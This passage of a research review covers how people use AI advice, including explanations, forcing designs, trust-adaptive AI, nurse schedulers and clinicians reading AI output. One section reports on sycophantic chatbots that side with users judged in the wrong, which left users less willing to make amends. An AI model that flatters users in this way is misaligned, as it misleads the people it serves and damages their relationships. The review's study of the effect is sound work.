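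Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on them and more on how to divide work between people and AI. Their finding is limited evidence against explanations, because it compares experiments that also differed in many other ways. An average could also hide benefits in hard, checkable tasks such as the large mazes. But the finding is consistent with the review and law-school experiments, in which researchers varied the explanation and kept the task the same.

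The same researchers later repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers and extract 1,955 results. Overall, as before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone in the 171 results that allowed this comparison (g = −0.35). The researchers' audits of the agents' work were small, though a second AI system found no incorrect figures in the 30 papers it checked.

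This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The paper doesn't report a similar link for gains over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors tested. As in the early experiments, the gains over people alone may have come from people deferring more to an AI that was more accurate than they were.

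### When the machine is much more accurate

One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows how much people's own ability matters. The researchers used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People identifying fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement, which is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

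A person who is less accurate than the AI also has a harder time improving on its answers. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 two-choice questions and a person is right on 60, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 41 questions, and the person will be right on only 3 of those. If she overrides the AI on 10 questions, including all 3 where she is right, she corrects 3 errors but introduces 7, which leaves 91 correct answers. She can beat the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right, but she is right in only about 1 of every 14 disagreements.

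If only average accuracy matters, it makes sense in such a case to let the AI decide. An explanation that brings people closer to the AI's accuracy by making them defer to it achieves the same thing more slowly. Besides legal responsibility, there is another reason to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some errors in fields such as radiology and bail decisions are rare but extremely harmful, and that having a person who prevents them may justify a loss of average accuracy. Bansal and colleagues warn that explanations could undermine this safeguard if they only reassure doctors and make them more compliant.

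Another option is to divide the work, with the AI doing only the parts it does better. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis tested a division fixed in advance. Their average gain over the better partner (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than those of people alone or of the better partner alone. This finding was also exploratory, so the tasks that researchers chose to divide may simply have suited collaboration.

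### Two sources of lost accuracy

Guo and colleagues' distinction between reliance loss and discrimination loss shows how an explanation can change whether people accept advice without improving their decisions. In the hotel-review example, all the loss came from poor discrimination, but the two losses can occur together.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-choice questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The information on the screen divides the questions into three groups. The AI is right on 36 of 40 in group A, 18 of 30 in group B and 6 of 30 in group C. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, and never following it gives 40. An ideal decision-maker would use the information to follow the AI in groups A and B and override it in group C, which gives 36 + 18 + 24 = 78 right answers. Using the information well therefore gives 18 more right answers than always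 following the AI.

A real user follows the AI on only 40 questions, of which 30 are in group A, 5 in group B and 5 in group C. If she chooses at random within each group, she can expect 62 right answers. The ideal decision-maker, if limited to following the AI 40 times, would do so on all of group A and nowhere else, for a score of 36 + 12 + 24 = 72. The two losses are then

reliance loss = (78 − 72) ÷ 18 = 0.33

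discrimination loss = (72 − 62) ÷ 18 = 0.56

Dividing each loss by 18 expresses it as a share of what the information is worth, which makes experiments with different tasks easier to compare. The next table gives each loss as a number of right answers and adds two imaginary explanations. The persuasive explanation leads the user to follow the AI on 36 questions in group A and 17 in each of the other groups. The informative explanation helps her recognise group A but doesn't change how often she follows the AI.

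| | Times she follows the AI | Best score at that rate | Her score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 72 | 62 | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasive explanation | 70 | 78 | 62 | 0 | 16 |
| Informative explanation | 40 | 72 | 72 | 6 | 0 |

With the persuasive explanation, she accepts the AI's advice at exactly the ideal rate, but her score does not change because she accepts more bad advice as well as more good advice. A researcher who measured only how often she followed the AI would judge the persuasive explanation a success and the informative one a failure.

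In this framework, an explanation doesn't help the ideal decision-maker because, as Guo and colleagues point out, it contains only information already in the case and the AI's recommendation, which she uses perfectly. Real people can benefit from explanations only because they miss some of that information or find it hard to use, for example when tracing a path through a large maze.

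## Nutrition advice and flattering chatbots: what users like and what helps them

Researchers often compare versions of a decision aid by asking users which one they trust or prefer. Another shortcut is to test whether users can predict what the system will recommend, on the assumption that those who can will also decide well with its help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both shortcuts with pictures of food.

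### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

Participants saw 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four photographs of plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal a mistake, for example when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

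In one experiment, 183 online workers learned each plate's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people answered the question about fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only its answers and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw examples for half of the plates and ingredients for the other half.

| Task and outcome | Examples | Ingredients |
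|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: predictions that were right | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: share who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

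People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, so the prediction test didn't show that examples would help them catch more of its errors. Their preferences didn't show this either, because people who made decisions trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although they missed more of its mistakes. The researchers repeated both experiments in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* and got the same main results.

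Preferences also reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people predicting the AI's answers had to study its explanations and so preferred the easier kind. People making decisions could skip the explanations, and may have thought an AI was more competent if its explanations were more demanding. But the researchers asked only the people predicting the AI's answers how demanding the explanations were, so their account of the people making decisions is partly a guess.

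A follow-up offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as had people who predicted what the AI would do. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but the sample is too small to be sure.

### Making people think first

If people skip explanations, a system could make them stop and think. Doctors sometimes interrupt quick judgements with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 online workers.

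Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in the picture. The researchers compared six designs:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestion and explanation, shown at once
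- the same, with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain
- a button that people had to click to see the suggestion
- a first answer without help, which people could change after seeing the suggestion
- a 30-second wait before the suggestion appeared

Each participant used two designs. For the main analysis, the researchers combined the two designs that showed advice immediately into one group and the three that forced people to think into another.

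| Outcome | No AI | Advice at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best possible swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
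| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing them to think reduced their over-reliance on the AI from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI, and their accuracy across all meals did not improve.

The averages in the table suggest why. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, accuracy on the other three-quarters must have been about

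(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 72% with advice at once

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 67% with forced thinking

Forced thinking seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad. Accuracy rose 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell about 5 when it was right. If those figures held for other systems, forced thinking would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. This estimate is rough, because the 5-point loss could be due to chance and people might treat a more accurate AI differently.

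The evidence that people disliked designs that forced them to think is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Participants found these designs significantly more complex, but the average differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. A clearer pattern was that participants who trusted and liked the system more were worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

Reactions also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, which psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues used a short questionnaire to split participants into two halves on this trait. In the half who enjoyed effort more, forced thinking reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57%, but it also lowered their trust (from 3.89 to 3.56) and their wish to use the system (from 3.75 to 3.44). In the other half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance, and neither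 rating changed significantly.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. This is possible, but they tested each half of the participants separately, and a significant result in only one half is weak evidence that the two differ. With the forcing designs, both halves found the right ingredient much more often when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show which one designers should use.

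### Answering first, tested again

Many experiments on AI advice ask people to answer before they see the advice, but few have compared this with showing the advice immediately. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of 15 students. The researchers analysed data from 298 of the 300 participants. About half answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and about half of each group saw explanations.

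Answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation by about 58%. This is a stronger result than the one in the abstract, which reports no evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance. Explanations made no detectable difference to over-reliance.

Studying a case before seeing the AI's advice may help mainly when the case contains visible evidence that the AI is wrong. This could explain why the result seems to contradict the meal experiment. People who studied a meal first could notice an ingredient the AI had missed, but people who studied a student's grades could not verify that the student would drop out.

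Answering first may also do harm when the person and the AI make the same mistake, because the AI's agreement can discourage the person from rechecking the answer. Spillner and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to advice. Their data don't show which explanation is right. Participants also received a flat fee for imaginary decisions, so they had little reason to double-check their answers.

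Reported trust was only weakly related to behaviour. It had a correlation of 0.25 with both how often people agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer, so differences in trust account for about 6% of the variation in each. People who said they knew more about the subject reported more trust but did not rely on the AI more.

People who answered before seeing the advice reported more trust when they were given explanations than when they were not (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), but those who saw the advice at once reported less (3.09 against 3.25). As in the experiments on fat content, people's opinion of an explanation depended on what they were doing when they saw it.

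### Adjusting help to the user's trust

The forcing designs interrupt everyone on every case. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to intervene only when a user's trust in the AI was very low or very high. Laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, with 20 to 30 people in each group. Each person worked on 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

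Doctors' trust ratings predicted their next decision. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across trust levels, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found, partly because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions made at each level of trust and then correlated the averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between people and cases, so trust can predict average behaviour well even if it predicts one person's decisions poorly.

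The AI added an argument for its answer when trust was 4 or below, and gave reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. The researchers compared these groups with others in which the AI never changed its behaviour.

| Change compared with an AI that never adapted | Arguments for the answer, at low trust | Reasons for doubt, at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| The error it was meant to reduce | under-reliance down 13–31% | over-reliance down 10–23% |
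| Over-reliance and under-reliance added together | down 9–38% | down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | up 10–19% | up 8–20% |

The ranges cover doctors with a well-calibrated AI, laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, and laypeople with an overconfident one. The largest reduction, 38%, is the best of three results and applies only to moments when trust was low and the person and the AI had disagreed. Showing the explanations every time helped less, and constantly showing arguments for the AI's answer made the doctors less accurate.

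A ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced errors of reliance among laypeople whose trust was high. When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking did not help. The explanations also worked with a real but small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was low or high, people's accuracy was 68% with the adaptive version and 58% with the ordinary one.

Some of the benefit may have come from waiting rather than from the explanations, because people who saw an argument for the AI's answer had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. The comparison also covers only moments when trust was low or high. Explanations can change how much people trust the AI later, so these moments may not have been comparable across groups.

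In ordinary use, a system would also have to find out how much the user trusts it. Asking after every decision would be tiresome, and the researchers' estimates from the record of earlier answers had a correlation of at most 0.51 with reported trust. An extreme rating may also be justified. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be reasonable if the AI is much more accurate than the user.

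### Explanations for nurse schedulers

These experiments mostly used invented tasks. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with people who would use such a system at work. At a German hospital, 12 ward managers and 4 nurses reviewed suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when the forecast showed too many staff. They judged six suggestions with a short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without one.

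In interviews, 11 of the 16 participants described the explanations as meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their average confidence in their decisions was 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without, on a seven-point scale. Questionnaires on trust and user experience showed no significant differences either.

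Eye-tracking glasses showed that the explanations attracted attention. Participants typically spent 19% of their viewing time on the suggestions when these came without explanations and 24% when they came with them. The share spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that people used the explanations as reassurance and checked the plan less.

That reading is plausible, but extra text takes time to read whether or not it affects judgement. With 16 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance. More importantly, the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't score whether each one was good, so an explanation could have led people to accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones without changing the total.

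### Chatbots that take the user's side

Each question in the nutrition experiments had a right answer, so researchers could check people's ratings against it. People also ask chatbots about quarrels with friends and relatives, where there is no such answer and most people would like to hear that they were right. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user too much.

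Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models available in 2025, including GPT-4o. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Models released since then may behave differently.

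Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

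The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports ratings of the AI for two of the experiments. The table shows the average rating among people who received supportive replies minus the average among those who received critical ones.

| Outcome | Imagined disputes, 804 people | Imagined disputes, 801 people | Real conflicts, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
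| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | – | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | – | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | – | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | – | +13% |

So people who received support liked the AI more and felt less need to make amends. In the middle experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had. Neither this label nor a warmer, more human style made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect seems to come from the support itself.

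The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret because there was no comparison group with a neutral chatbot or without a chatbot. One version of the chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other had hidden instructions to treat them as the opposite. The difference may therefore come partly from the critical version making people more apologetic, not only from the flattering version making them less so.

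Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. If so, the chatbot that condemned their behaviour gave them the worse advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because forum members had already judged the writer to be in the wrong. In all three experiments, the researchers measured what people intended to do but did not check whether they apologised.

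Cheng and colleagues warn that users' preference for flattery gives developers little reason to reduce it, and that training on users' ratings could increase it. The experiments support the claim that users prefer flattery, but users rated the quality of supportive replies only 9% higher, even when the alternative was a chatbot that called their behaviour morally unacceptable. A chatbot that raised the other person's point of view more gently might lose very little approval. This change is also worth testing because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often than the critical ones did.

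### When ratings are a good guide

Ratings can differ from results because users notice a design's drawbacks more easily than its benefits. Everyone notices a 30-second wait, but users who never learn the right answer can't see that the wait helped them avoid an error. The meal experiment supports this only in part. People found the forcing designs more complex than advice shown at once, but rated the task about equally difficult with both (2.84 against 2.86 on a five-point scale). Annoyance with the procedure may therefore affect ratings more than mental effort does.

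Users must then judge the advice by other signs. The puzzle solvers did this when their usefulness ratings followed the AI's confidence labels more than the quality of its advice. Agreement is an especially misleading sign because it is pleasant and can seem impartial. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

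Users' ratings are more reliable when a benefit appears in most cases. In the meal experiment, people preferred having an AI to having none, and they were more accurate with it. In the experiment on fat content, people who saw explanations rated the AI more helpful than those who saw only its answers (3.78 against 3.26 on a five-point scale) and were right more often (74% against 68%). But the ratings did not show which kind of explanation helped people on the quarter of plates where the AI was wrong. For a system that seldom errs, ratings would probably be an even worse guide to how well people catch its errors.

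Users can also tell when they don't understand a display. The nurse schedulers saw staffing forecasts with a shaded band whose width showed how uncertain each forecast was. They often complained about the band, and their confidence in their decisions was 3.94 out of 7 with it and 5.00 without it. Their complaints were justified, because when asked which day was most uncertain, many pointed to the highest part of the band instead of the widest. But a display that people understood perfectly could also lower their confidence, and should do so if the forecasts were poor.

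Feedback brings people's opinions of AI advice closer to its results. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the right answer after every problem, and their trust correlated at 0.43 with a running score of the AI's recent successes and failures. Visible errors may have the same effect. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people valued explanations more highly when the explanations saved them more work. Personal advice seldom comes with such clear evidence of whether it worked. Someone whose chatbot talks her out of apologizing may lose a friend and never learn that an apology would have helped.

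## Doctors reading scans and making diagnoses with AI

Most participants in the experiments described so far were judging things they knew little about. Doctors have years of training and often know facts about the patient that the AI lacks, so they should be better at telling good advice from bad.

### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard system for categorising breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

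The last column of the table combines the two accuracy figures to estimate each group's score on those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Estimated score on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups did worse than that because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and failed to correct most of the wrong ones.

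The researchers could compare each radiologist's ratings when the advice was right with their ratings when it was wrong. But radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. The system's error rate was also artificial. If the system had been wrong only once in 20 cases and the inexperienced radiologists had behaved the same way, more than four-fifths of their mistakes would have come from rejecting right advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

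In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 cases, both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. False AI findings can therefore cause errors that readers would not have made alone.

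### A strong model that didn't raise accuracy

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested a real AI with its natural errors. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The two broad categories in the main results are cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

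The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the stage of the experiment, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and never used clinical histories. Before starting, the radiologists read about its performance and saw its output for 50 example patients.

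Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used a panel of five experienced chest specialists as their standard. They counted a condition as present if the panel's average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with these experts, though the main results held under several other definitions.

The AI had an area under the curve of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but made them no more accurate on average. But clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

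AI made no difference on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when they gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when they gave it an intermediate one. Radiologists also did better with AI when they had been unsure, but worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. They could have gained overall, since an ideal combination of their assessments and the AI predictions would have reached an area under the curve of 0.88.

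### Counting the same evidence twice

Extra information can't make a perfectly rational doctor's decisions worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues show that it would also help a doctor whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight, though it would help that doctor less. They propose that AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse because radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they already know, even though both come largely from the same X-ray.

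Suppose half the patients in a group have fluid in their lungs. A hazy patch appears on the X-rays of 80% of those with fluid and 20% of those without. A radiologist sees the patch and correctly puts the chance of fluid at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI then flags the X-ray. If the AI flags every X-ray with a hazy patch and no others, the flag adds no information and the chance is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the flag as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure.

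The same mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of all patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks a particular patient has a 50% chance of having it, and the AI says 30%. For a patient she knew nothing about, a prediction of 30% would be a reason to worry, because it is three times the usual rate. It would multiply the odds by

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 3.9

If she applies this to her own odds of 1 to 1, her estimate rises from 50% to 79%. But when an X-ray looks this suspicious and the patient has the condition, the AI usually gives a probability higher than 30%. Suppose that, among such X-rays, the AI gives a probability of 30% for one in five patients with the condition and two in five without it. The prediction should then halve her odds to 1 to 2, making the right estimate 33%.

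To test whether radiologists reason like this, Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without AI. Some radiologists waited at least two weeks before rereading an X-ray, so that they would be less likely to remember it. Others read it without AI first and with AI later. A machine-learning model used the panel's verdicts to estimate how likely each condition was, given the radiologist's reading without AI and the AI's prediction.

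They then described the radiologists' estimates with this equation:

log-odds of estimate with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of estimate without AI

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds. For a rational radiologist, b and d would both equal 1, and she would account for what she already knew when calculating the evidence.

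The researchers compared a version of the equation that ignores the overlap with two that allow for it. The version that ignores it fit best by a wide margin, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The radiologists apparently gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, and also misread what the evidence meant. With b = 0.26, the radiologist in the second example would raise her estimate from 50% to 59%, when she should lower it. Her mistake would be larger if she gave the AI's evidence full weight.

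As a further check, the researchers sorted readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap. The table shows how the average error actually changed when radiologists had AI. Error is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the estimated probability and the panel's verdict. It averaged about 0.22 overall.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
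|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves it the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their share of readings, these changes add up to about 0.002, so smaller losses in three quarters of readings cancelled large gains in the other quarter.

The explanation fits the results well, but it is an inference from the radiologists' estimates. Nobody asked the radiologists how they combined the evidence, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The inference also assumes that the probabilities radiologists reported without AI capture everything that both they and the AI saw in the X-ray. The researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that radiologists just report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, because radiologists lowered their estimates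 when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

### Giving the whole case to one party

When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate than radiologists who had seen its predictions. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated who should handle each case, depending on the AI's prediction and how harmful it would be to miss a condition.

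For cloudy areas in the lungs, they found that the AI should handle nearly every case if a missed condition costs less than $100. If a missed condition costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, this division would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save about $4.90 of the $10 that each reading costs. If radiologists combined their own reading with the AI's prediction perfectly, many more cases would go to radiologists who can see that prediction.

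These are calculations from the experiment's data, not results from a clinic that worked this way. They cover one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew the AI sent them only its uncertain ones. The AI was an image classifier first described in 2019, and a more accurate one would probably change which cases should go to whom.

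### Language models and diagnostic reasoning

A chatbot can discuss a whole case, including the patient's history, which the X-ray model was not given. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use ordinary sources such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, an older model.

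For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and the next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from −4 to 8, so a useful gain is still possible. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

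Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may not have known how to prompt the model effectively. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone, whereas physicians wrote their own. Physicians may also have rejected good advice, but the scores don't show how often. Part of the gap between the model's scores and the physicians' may come from the scoring, which gave no points for missing entries. A chatbot can write out every relevant finding in seconds, while the physicians had limited time. The model also benefited from case summaries that clinicians had prepared, so it didn't have to interview or examine anyone.

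Access to the same model did help in a trial at the same three institutions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with ordinary sources alone.

Training might help physicians benefit more from using an AI model. KAUST's talk announcement *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) credits a structured AI course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The figure seems to come from a trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. But all 60 physicians in that trial had received training, so comparisons among them can't show how much of the gain came from the course.

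Physicians trained to use AI can still follow its wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases each and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Half received error-free advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

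| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score on those cases by about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

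KAUST wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted. Those physicians had error-free AI advice, so the trial shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice, but not that they would have done better without AI.

### Warnings, live advice and polyps

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For all the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of those given by three models from different families.

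Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). As with the red message beside the unusual apartments, a warning about a particular case seems useful, although the trial can't separate the effects of the warning and the general accuracy figure. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to catch. If several models make the same error without it being planted, the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

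*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant that helped doctors while they talked with patients. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. In randomly chosen consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses.

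| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the three | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| First diagnosis matched the AI's, when the AI was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. Doctors who never saw the AI's wrong suggestion still gave the same wrong diagnosis 39% of the time, so the matches in the last row include many errors that doctors make on their own.

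The comparison favoured the AI in some ways. Doctors without it couldn't look anything up, though they could in practice. The simulated patients and the assistant both ran on versions of GPT-4o, so the assistant may have been better at interpreting these patients than real ones. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

The evidence from real patients is strongest for tools that point to something a doctor can check. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. The doctor can look directly at a suspected polyp, so checking the advice takes little effort, as it did with the highlighted paths through large mazes. Finding more polyps doesn't by itself show how many patients avoided cancer.

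### Feeling surer about fractures

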